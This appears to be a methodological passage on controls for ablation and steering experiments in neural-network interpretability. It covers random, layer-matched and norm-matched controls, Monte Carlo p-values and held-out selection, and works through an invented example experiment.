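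Backup components can hide a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny model whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting only one of them to zero changes nothing because the other still carries the input. Setting both to zero makes the output wrong whenever *X* is 1. Single ablations would therefore suggest that neither component matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

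The same thing happens in large models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports that disabling all blocks of one type in image-recognition models reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from disabling them one by one. A candidate whose ablation has no more effect than a random ablation may therefore still perform the function being tested when the rest of the model is intact. Bots and colleagues add that a study with a null result may simply have been too small to detect a difference.

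An intervention other than removal can reveal the influence of a component that has a backup. In the tiny model, setting *A* to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that *A* influences the output. Researchers do this in real models by inserting a component's activation from a different prompt, which is called activation patching.

### What each kind of control rules out

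Each design targets a different rival explanation for the drop.

| Control | Rival explanation | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random components, same number and type | Removing this many components always does this much harm | The candidate is in a fragile layer or has an unusually large output |
| Random components from the same layers | The layer is fragile | The candidate's output is larger than its neighbours' |
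| Random change of equal norm at the same place | Any change of this size does the harm | The model is more sensitive to changes in some directions |
| Same ablation on an off-target task | The candidate matters for everything | The candidate serves other tasks that nobody tested |
| Same analysis on a network with random weights | The method finds such results in any network | The result is real but has a different interpretation |
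| Hook that changes nothing | The code itself alters the model | The hook acts on the wrong component |

**Random components.** A random control set should match the candidate set in the type of components as well as their number. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of all heads and MLP blocks, but up to 41% of the components that Li and Subramani identified for a task. A candidate set of 50 could therefore contain 20 MLP blocks, while a random set of 50 chosen without regard to type would contain about two. Li and Subramani match both type and number, and draw the control from outside the candidate set. No such control exists if the candidate set contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks.

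*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reverses the comparison and measures how many random neurons must be ablated to match the damage from ablating the candidate set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost all accuracy on four benchmarks only when the random set approached 10% of all neurons. This gives a sense of scale, but the candidate set could still consist of generally important neurons.

Ablating heads does more damage in some layers than in others, so a random set drawn from the whole model may be a weak control for candidate heads concentrated in a fragile layer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, three of the five candidate heads are in GPT-2 small's first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. A layer-matched set replaces them with three of the nine other heads in the first layer and one of the 11 other heads in each of the other two layers, so there are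 10,164 possible sets.

Researchers can match other properties too, such as the norm of a head's output or how much it attends to an image, but every added requirement shrinks the pool of eligible components. Running several controls, each matched on one or two properties, is usually better than looking for a single component that resembles the candidate in every way.

The natural control for removing a direction in activation space is removing a random direction, but the random change should be rescaled to the same length as the candidate's. In a thousand-dimensional space, a random direction accounts for on average a thousandth of the activations' squared length. If the candidate direction accounts for a tenth, removing it makes a change with a hundred times the squared length, so without rescaling the random direction is far too mild a control.

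Kousar and Zia's method works for any component. They record the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffle the numbers in that change, and add the result to the original output. If the ablation changes three activations by 3, 0 and −4, a shuffled version might change them by −4, 3 and 0. Both changes have length 5, but the shuffled one keeps the block's original output and only adds a disturbance to it. The difference in damage therefore reflects the direction of the change, because its size and location are the same in both cases.

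Shuffling can put a large change in a position where activations are normally small. To check for this, Kousar and Zia also reversed the signs of randomly chosen numbers, which preserves each number's size. About half the numbers stay the same as in the real ablation, so this is a weaker control. When ablating several blocks together, they also tried applying the same shuffle to every block, because independent shuffles destroy any alignment between the blocks' changes and so may do less damage.

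*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches norms for features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. It adds random features one at a time until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the candidate features. The control may contain more features than the candidate set, but the two ablations remove similar amounts of activation.

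A head that helps with every task would pass all the controls so far, because removing it does more harm than removing its neighbours. To test for this, the researcher ablates the same head and measures performance on another, off-target task. If the target score falls and the off-target score does not, the head's general importance is unlikely to explain the drop.

An off-target task can reveal damage only if the model's score on it can fall. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small scores 0% on the off-target arithmetic task before any ablation, so an ablation cannot lower its accuracy. The study therefore uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which can fall even when the model gets every question wrong.

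Drops on two tasks are also hard to compare if one task is more sensitive to damage. Li and Subramani avoid this by comparing ablations on the same task. They take the drop caused by ablating the task's own components and subtract the average drop caused by ablating other tasks' components. Another solution is to compute the difference between target and off-target damage for the candidate set and every random set, then check whether the candidate's difference is unusual.

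Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether their measure could mistake general damage for a specific effect. In models that read both images and text, they blocked selected heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. For comparison, they blocked sets that should cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. These lowered the probability by at most 0.025, while the candidate set of 100 heads lowered it by about 0.125. Such deliberately harsh controls address the concern that random sets are too mild.

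*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The equivalent control for a language model is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. In one such test, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

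A network with random weights is a more useful control for the procedure that finds "important" components than for the ablation itself. The random network cannot do the task, so an ablation has no accuracy to remove. But if the procedure gives equally convincing results for the random network, its results for the trained one mean little. Milder versions of this control randomise only one block or use a checkpoint from early in training.

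A hook is a piece of code that reads or replaces activations while the model runs. A hook that replaces a component's output with the same output should leave every score unchanged. If any score changes, the software has introduced a difference, perhaps through rounding or by switching to another method of calculation. Kousar and Zia's hook of this kind left every prediction unchanged. For a model that samples its responses, the easiest check is to compare token probabilities before sampling.

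This test would not detect a hook in the wrong place, such as one that acts after the output projection has mixed the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* adds automatic checks that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers, leaves all other heads' unchanged, and has no effect once removed.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to exist. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide for medical researchers, describes positive and negative controls as research questions whose answer is already known. If a method finds no effect in a positive control, its failure to find one elsewhere is uninformative.

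Kousar and Zia needed a positive control because, in the MambaVision models, disabling a single block did hardly more harm than a shuffled change of the same size. They ran the same test on two other image models and found that the real ablation did more harm than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 percentage points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. This shows that the test can detect a difference, but it is weaker evidence that the test would have detected a small one, because ablating a block does several times as much damage in those two models as in MambaVision. A good positive control should have an effect about as large as the one under investigation.

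Copying is a convenient task for a positive control in language models. Kousar and Zia fixed the input-dependent part of each layer in the small language model mamba-130m, then asked it to repeat random sequences of tokens. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero in most versions of the test. A researcher studying attention heads could ablate induction heads on text with repeated patterns.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

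With *B* random ablations, there are *B* + 1 effects to compare, including the candidate's. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no different from a random draw from the same pool. If so, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *B* + 1, ignoring ties. If *b* controls match or exceed the candidate's effect, the probability of a rank at least this high is

*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

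The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the candidate itself. Without it, a candidate that beats all five of its controls would have a p-value of zero, even though a randomly chosen component would beat all five one time in six.

When no control matches the candidate, *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), and no result can be smaller than this.

| Random ablations | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
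| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

Testing several candidates requires more controls. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and corrected for this with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which becomes 0.57 after the correction. With 250, it is 0.004, which becomes 0.048. They used 250 random sets for the two most promising candidates, and both beat all 250.

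The number of distinct controls also limits how small the p-value can be. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so a single candidate head has only 11 layer-matched alternatives, and the smallest valid p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. A program that draws 1,000 times from those 11 heads could report *p* = 0.001, but a head chosen at random would still have the largest effect in its layer one time in 12.

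A common mistake is to compare the candidate with a confidence interval around the controls' mean. That interval narrows as the number of controls grows, while the spread of the individual controls stays about the same, so a candidate can lie outside the interval and still be typical of random sets. Kadir and Sonntag tested how well sets of heads could steer a model's answers, and their layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies that they discuss had each used a single random set, which could have scored almost anywhere in such a range.

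Reporting how many standard deviations the candidate lies above the controls can mislead too. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, and ablating these sets did so much damage that the measured spread kept growing as the study added draws. The rank-based p-value avoids this problem because it depends only on how many controls reach the candidate's effect, not on how far they exceed it.

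### Why the candidate needs fresh questions

The rank argument fails if the researcher chose the candidate for its large effect on the same questions. The largest of 144 measured effects is larger than the other 143 by definition, even if no head has a real effect.

Picking the heads with the largest estimated effects can make those effects look much larger than they are. If none of 144 heads matters and each effect is estimated independently with a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will be about 5 points on average, and the five largest will average more than 4. When the same heads are tested on new questions, their estimated effects will be close to zero on average.

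Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with variance τ², and the estimates have an error variance of *s*², the expected true effect of a selected head is

estimated effect × τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the estimates have a standard error of 2 points, on average only a fifth of an estimate reflects the true effect. The largest estimate among 144 heads would be about 5.9 points, but the expected true effect of that head would be 1.2 points.

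Held-out questions solve this problem. The researcher splits the questions before measuring any effects, chooses the candidate using one part, and measures the candidate and the controls on the other. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find the components for each task and another 200 to test them. If questions share passages or templates, each cluster should stay within one part. Otherwise, a head that happens to suit one template will look good in both parts.

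A significant result on held-out questions rules out luck in the selection of heads, but it doesn't show that those heads have a particular role in the task. Heads differ in general importance, so whatever the task, the heads with the largest effects in one half of the data will usually have larger effects than random heads in the other half.

### Activations that never occur in training

Zero ablation can do damage beyond the loss of information because each layer adjusts during training to earlier components' outputs, which may never be close to zero. A component that always contributes about the same amount acts as a constant in later calculations. Setting it to zero removes that constant as well as the information.

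As an invented example, let one activation have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The information about the prompt is in the variation around 10. The three common replacement values change the activation by different amounts:

| Ablation | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | 10² + 1² = 101 |
| Mean | 1² = 1 |
| Resample | 1² + 1² = 2 |

Resample ablation makes a larger change than mean ablation because both the original value and its replacement vary. But the replacement is always a value the component really produces, which an average may not be. For example, the average of a head's outputs for "John" and "Mary" need not correspond to any name. The resampled value can still conflict with the other activations, which come from the original prompt, so no replacement is completely neutral.

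A random ablation by the same method only partly controls for the disturbance that zeroing itself causes. Zeroing random heads also creates unfamiliar activations, but if the candidate's average output is much larger than theirs, zeroing it causes a much bigger disturbance. Choosing random heads with a similar output norm or switching to mean ablation reduces this difference. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, a sensible check for any study that relies on zeroing, and reached the same conclusions.

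For mean ablation, the average should come from the same kind of input as the test. Kousar and Zia found a difference of 0.23 points between real and shuffled ablations on larger images when they computed the averages from images of that size. When they reused averages from smaller images, the difference disappeared, because the mismatch added the same kind of disturbance to both ablations. An average computed from ordinary web text could cause a similar problem in a test on arithmetic prompts.

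### From an effect to a mechanism

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranks claims about a component by strength. The two weakest, which require no ablation, are that the component's activity correlates with a behavior and that a classifier can extract relevant information from it. The three stronger claims require interventions.

- **The component has an effect.** Ablating it lowers the score on held-out questions by more than ablating comparable components does. This claim needs random controls matched on type, layer and, if possible, norm, and a hook that has passed its tests.
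- **The component makes a specific contribution.** Its effect is larger on the target task than on other tasks, and the difference is larger than for random components. This claim needs off-target tasks with room for a drop. Several tasks are better than one, and those most similar to the target are the most informative.
- **The component has a particular mechanism.** It carries out a stated step of the computation. This claim needs evidence about what the component does with different inputs, which ablation alone cannot provide.

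Suppose a researcher claims that a head copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The researcher can test this by replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt where a different word followed. If the claim is right, the model should become more likely to predict that different word. Ablating the head would show only that the prediction got worse. The appropriate negative control is to make the same replacement in random heads, which shows how often an unrelated head would produce the predicted change.

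More than one mechanism may fit the results. In the tiny model with two copies of the input, "*A* carries the input" and "*B* carries the input" both explain its ordinary behavior perfectly, because either copy is enough when the other is missing. Setting *A* to 1 while the input is 0 contradicts the explanation that involves only *B*, and doing the same to *B* contradicts the one that involves only *A*. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that still fits the evidence.

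## What ablation experiments with controls have found

Researchers first used negative controls on neural networks to test methods that describe a network without disabling any part of it. Some of those methods gave convincing results regardless of what the network had learned. Controls for ablation experiments follow the same logic.

### Earlier tests of explanations

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that the map should change when the network's weights do. They randomised the weights, either all at once, cumulatively through the layers or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. A 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, reports that the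 maps produced by guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

Whether a saliency method passes the sanity check depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised.

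A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations. A high score may mean that the model encodes the property, or only that the probe is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to distinguish the two. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and relabels the text to match (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

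*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. The model's activations also encode the identity of the word, so the model may contribute to that success.

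A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

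Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for circuits, the small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task. The tests cover how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior, how far the behavior is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Hand-built circuits came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

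### A hook in the wrong place

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang of Stanford University applied several controls to attention heads in GPT-2 small. In the target task, copying, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. The off-target task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang generated 200 prompts for each task and used half of the copying prompts to choose heads and the other half to test them.

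The study began when Huang, while checking an existing program for ablating heads, found that its hook acted after the output projection instead of before it. Huang then measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with this hook and with a correct one. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and there was no overlap between their five most important heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

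The faulty hook ran normally and changed the model's output, so the results alone would not have revealed the error. Random ablations with the same hook would probably not have revealed it either. Some mixed slices do more damage than others, so the slices a researcher picked as most damaging would also have done more damage than random slices on new prompts.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

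GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts. Accuracy is a poor measure at both extremes because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one. For example, if the model gives the right word a probability of 60% and the runner-up 5%, an ablation that cuts the 60% to 20% does serious damage, but accuracy stays the same as long as the right word is still the most likely.

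The 0% accuracy on arithmetic is the more serious problem for a claim about specificity. If Huang had measured accuracy, ablating the heads might have reduced copying while arithmetic stayed at 0%, which would have looked like perfect evidence that the heads play no role in arithmetic.

The results were different when measured by the log-probability of the right answer. Log-probability is given here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a loss of *x* nats multiplies the probability by e⁻ˣ. Ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on copying and, judging from the difference Huang reports, by about 0.27 nats on arithmetic, or about two thirds as much.

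Log-probability also has a weakness, because it can hide real damage when the right answer is unlikely. On average, GPT-2 small gives the right sum a probability of about 1 in 1,700. An ablation that only makes the model less certain spreads probability over all tokens, which can raise the probability of such an answer. An off-target task that the model gets right about half the time would avoid both problems.

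### Five heads against a thousand random sets

Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on the first half of the copying prompts and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five. The table shows average losses in nats. The range for the random sets runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Comparison | Selected heads | Random sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, heads from any layer | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.001 |
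| Copying, heads from the same layers | 0.412 | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.001 |
| Copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.078 |
| DistilGPT2, copying | 0.586 | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) | 0.001 |
| DistilGPT2, copying minus arithmetic | 0.492 | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) | 0.001 |

The effect on copying is real and fairly large. Ablation lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by a third. Ablating a random head cuts it by 3% on average. A bootstrap over the held-out prompts gave an interval from 0.353 to 0.474 nats, but all the prompts follow one template, so the interval does not apply to other kinds of copying.

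The p-value of 0.001 is less informative than it seems, because the heads ranked almost the same in both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974) and very few of the roughly 481 million possible sets of five heads could match the five strongest. The effect size is more informative. It was 14 times the average for random heads and eight times the average for heads from the same layers.

Huang ablated each of the 144 heads separately and used the average of five single-head effects as the effect of a set, for both the selected heads and the random ones. The 1,000 controls therefore took almost no extra computation, but the conclusion applies only to heads individually and misses any that compensate for each other's loss. The whole analysis took 199 seconds on one computer without a graphics card, so ablating five heads at once would have been feasible for at least some sets.

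The selected heads in GPT-2 small matter for copying, but there is little evidence that their effect is specific to copying. Ablating them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but enough random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the analysis with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. The difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, although ablating the selected heads again hurt copying more than ablating any of the control sets.

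The same test clearly supported specificity on DistilGPT2. Because the results differed between two models in the same family, neither can be generalised. Huang also used only zero ablation. Li and Janson found that the zeros themselves caused most of the damage from zeroing a typical component, so mean or resample ablation might give a much smaller effect than 0.412 nats.

### How other studies chose their controls

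In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B continues patterns such as ABA and ABB made from arbitrary tokens. They proposed that some heads turn tokens into abstract variables, others predict the next variable, and a third group looks up the token that variable stands for. They used activation patching to score every head on each function. They then ablated the top head, the top two, and so on through the whole model. In the control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head from the same layer in place of each of these heads.

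When Yang and colleagues ablated the top heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control, this happened only after they had ablated almost every head in the model. The control heads came from the same layers as the top heads, so the difference cannot be due to the top heads being in more fragile layers.

The control heads were the ones least likely to matter, so the gap is probably wider than random control heads would have produced. The experiment shows that the patching scores predict the damage from ablation, but not how unusual the top heads are. It also cannot give a Monte Carlo p-value, because the procedure allows only one control set of each size.

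Yang and colleagues scored the heads on 20 prompts and tested them on another 20. This keeps selection and testing separate, but 20 is a small number of clusters. The ablation experiments also had no off-target task, though another result suggests that one would have been useful. The heads' scores for predicting the next variable correlated at 0.82 with a measure of their contribution to function vectors, which represent a task the model has picked up from examples in the prompt. Such heads probably contribute to many tasks besides abstract rules. The case for the three jobs therefore rests mainly on the patching experiments, in which activations from another prompt changed the answer in the predicted direction.

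In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and language models everyday problems, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove, and found that both made similar mistakes. They then ranked the attention heads of Gemma 4 12B by whether each responded more to a problem's incidental content or to its abstract structure. For each set size *k*, they ablated the top *k* heads of each kind and, as controls, five random sets of *k* heads from outside both groups.

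Ablating content-sensitive heads weakened the match between the model's answers and people's more than ablating random heads did, while ablating abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less. The abstraction-sensitive heads are a valuable control because the same procedure selected both groups. Their result shows that being selected is not enough to make a head harmful to remove.

Five random draws give a rough average, but the smallest possible p-value at any one set size *k* is 1/6. Studdiford and Lupyan instead fitted a regression across all set sizes, which gave a *t*-statistic of −14.7 for content-sensitive heads compared with random heads. This probably overstates the evidence, because the top 20 heads include the top 10 and every ablation uses the same prompts, so the results at different sizes are far from independent. They also raised *k* to half of all heads, but once *k* exceeds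 a third of all heads, fewer than *k* remain outside the two groups to sample from.

The random heads did not come from the same layers as the candidates either. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, so the fragility of early layers could explain part of the result.

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) attribute the processing of words like "not" to a few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. They also ablated random heads, but report only that the results were "flat or noisy", without the number of draws or the size of the effects. Readers cannot calculate a p-value or judge whether the noise was as large as the claimed effect. A second control replaced activations with identical copies and changed nothing, but this tests only the software. They also do not specify whether they removed a head's slice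 before or after the output projection. Huang got two unrelated lists of heads from these two methods.

The missing numbers matter because the effect of ablation was inconsistent. Al Mofael and colleagues measured the log-probability of a word after an affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated version. Ablating the selected heads raised this score on the study's own sentences but lowered it from 0.762 to 0.755 on an external set of 360 sentence pairs. A "rescue" step, meant to restore the original score by inserting activations from the affirmative sentence, moved the score further from its original value on the study's own sentences.

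The score is also hard to interpret. The study counts a positive value as a failure to understand negation, but a model also gets a positive value if it assigns "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". The selected heads may well influence the score, but the experiments are weak evidence that they form a circuit for negation.

### Explanations of random networks

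All these studies used some method to pick which heads to ablate, and that method needs its own control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects evidence that many methods, including saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many separate features), give plausible results even for networks with random weights.

The list also includes methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm. In very small models, exhaustive searches have found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, even when the weights were random.

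The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on many randomised networks and computes a Monte Carlo p-value, which can fall below 0.05 with as few as 20 networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the tests by Shi and colleagues the closest precedent and extends the idea to other kinds of explanation.

BERT failed this test on the sentiment task. The study also included two other probing tasks, again with 100 randomised networks for each. On the parts-of-speech task, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

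The other task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small research model. The randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and only the later layers were random. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers gave slightly better predictions than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was about 25 times the spread among the random networks.

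Most of the geographical knowledge was already in the embeddings, but a comparison with random guessing would have made it look as if the trained layers had added it. BERT's failure to beat the random networks on sentiment does not show that it contains no information about sentiment. The test measures only what the trained network adds to what a random network provides, and a random network still passes on much of its input. Even random vectors differ between "terrible" and "superb", so a probe can learn which is which.

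### Steering with chosen and random directions

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. Researchers often take the average difference between a model's activations on examples with and without some behavior, and add it to the residual stream while the model answers. The basic negative control adds a random direction of the same length.

Random directions used as controls sometimes have no effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B for explaining things by analogy. Adding it raised the study's main score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random directions left the score at about 3.22.

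*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from outputs labelled "social", using 100 matched random seeds in each condition, and found that the random direction itself had an effect. The table shows the change in the share of social outputs, in percentage points. For the chosen direction, each figure relative to no steering is the sum of the two contrasts that the paper reports.

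| Condition | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, relative to no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Chosen direction added, relative to no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Chosen direction added, relative to random | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Chosen direction subtracted, relative to no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Chosen direction subtracted, relative to random | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The 95% intervals for the random direction exclude zero at both strengths. The chosen direction seems better at suppressing social outputs than at producing them when compared with the unsteered model, but better at producing them when compared with the random direction. It clearly does both, but the study used only one random direction, and another might have raised the share of social outputs instead of lowering it. A dozen or more random directions would be needed to decide which the chosen direction does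 better.

A random direction of the same length can still be too weak a control if the model happens to be insensitive to it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) addresses this by also matching side effects. Raj steered four models on seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal, and compared the real directions with three controls. The first was random directions of equal length. The second was directions computed from examples with shuffled labels, which tested whether the method of computing directions produces an effect by itself. The third was directions that changed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real ones did. The real directions did substantially better than all three controls.

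Raj fixed the layer and strength of each intervention before the final test. The gains on new questions closely followed those seen during selection, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Side effects were less predictable, and a direction can beat every random control and still damage other abilities. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on any of three general benchmarks, only 37.5% of the interventions both kept their effect and stayed within that limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

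*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested, among other things, whether Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, can notice a concept that researchers have injected into its activations. This test needed an off-target control because the injected vectors might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

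Comparing a steering direction with random directions does not show what it controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared directions for several behaviors with five random ones of equal length. In the original answer format, the standardized effect was 4.94 and barely changed with the choice of random direction. With the answer labels reversed, the average effect was zero. Reversing the labels should have made little difference if the directions controlled only the behavior, so they must also have pushed the model toward particular labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that a steering direction is a way to control a model, and that showing the model itself uses that direction to represent a concept requires further evidence.

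## Analysing one ablation experiment from start to finish

In an invented experiment, a researcher suspects that four attention heads, two in each of two layers, help a model with a task. The researcher chose these heads using other questions and tests them on 60 held-out questions, no two of which share a passage or template. The model answers every question ten times intact, ten times with the four candidate heads ablated, and ten times with each of 99 layer-matched random sets of four heads ablated.

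| Condition | Responses | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 600 | 70% | |
| Candidate heads ablated | 600 | 55% | 15 points |
| Random heads ablated (average of 99 sets) | 59,400 | 66% | 4 points |

Ablating random heads also lowers accuracy, so the 15-point drop overstates the effect specific to the candidate heads. The better estimand for that effect is the difference in accuracy between the control and candidate ablations, 66% − 55% = 11 points.

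### An interval for the contrast

The researcher first calculates the contrast separately for each question. If the model answers a question correctly four times out of ten with the candidate ablated, and an average of 7.5 times out of ten with random heads ablated, the contrast for that question is 35 percentage points. This calculation doesn't include the intact model's responses, so random variation in them cannot affect the contrast. The researcher uses the intact model only to measure how much accuracy each ablation removes.

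The 60 contrasts average 11 points, with a standard deviation of 30. Resampling whole questions, each with its responses in all 101 conditions, gives a standard error of about 30/√60 = 3.9 points and a 95% interval from 3.4 to 18.6. Using the *t* multiplier for 60 clusters barely changes the interval (3.3 to 18.7), so 60 questions are enough for the simple method.

An analyst who treated all the responses as independent would get a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/600 + 0.66 × 0.34/59,400), or about 2.0 points, and an interval from 7.0 to 15.0. The lower end is twice as high as it should be, so the analyst would rule out contrasts of 4, 5 or 6 points, which the correct interval includes.

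More responses per question would not narrow the correct interval much. Suppose the variance of responses within a question averages 0.11 in each ablated condition. Ten responses to the candidate ablation then add 0.011 to the variance of the contrast, out of a total of 0.30² = 0.09. The controls add almost nothing because each question has 990 control responses. Most of the spread therefore comes from real differences between questions, and the researcher should look at the questions on which the ablation does damage.

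### The candidate's rank among the controls

The 99 random ablations lower accuracy by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. None reaches the candidate's 15-point drop, so the Monte Carlo p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01.

The result is compatible with a few in every hundred layer-matched sets of heads doing as much damage as the candidate. If 3% did, 99 random draws would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

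The researcher could save a lot of computation by sampling only one response per question for each control, but the test would be less sensitive. Random variation in the responses would raise the standard deviation of the control drops from 3 points to about 5, and one or two of the 99 controls might reach 15 points by chance. The test would remain valid, because extra noise in the controls makes it harder for the candidate to stand out. Measuring the candidate with more noise than the controls, however, could produce false positives.

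### Two kinds of uncertainty

The interval shows how far the contrast might change with new questions, while the p-value shows how often an arbitrary set of heads from the same layers would do as much damage on these questions. Because they measure different things, either can be convincing when the other is not.

Suppose the candidate's true drop were only 7 points and the researcher had 6,000 questions. The contrast would be 3 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 3.8. This would be strong evidence that the candidate matters more than the average random set. But 7 points is one standard deviation above the controls' mean. If the control drops follow a bell curve, about 16% of random sets would do at least as much damage, no matter how many questions the researcher added.

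The opposite can happen when the damage is concentrated in a few questions. If the contrasts in the original experiment had a standard deviation of 45 points instead of 30, the interval would run from −0.4 to 22.4. The candidate would still have done more damage than all 99 controls on these 60 questions, but there might be no difference on a new set of questions.

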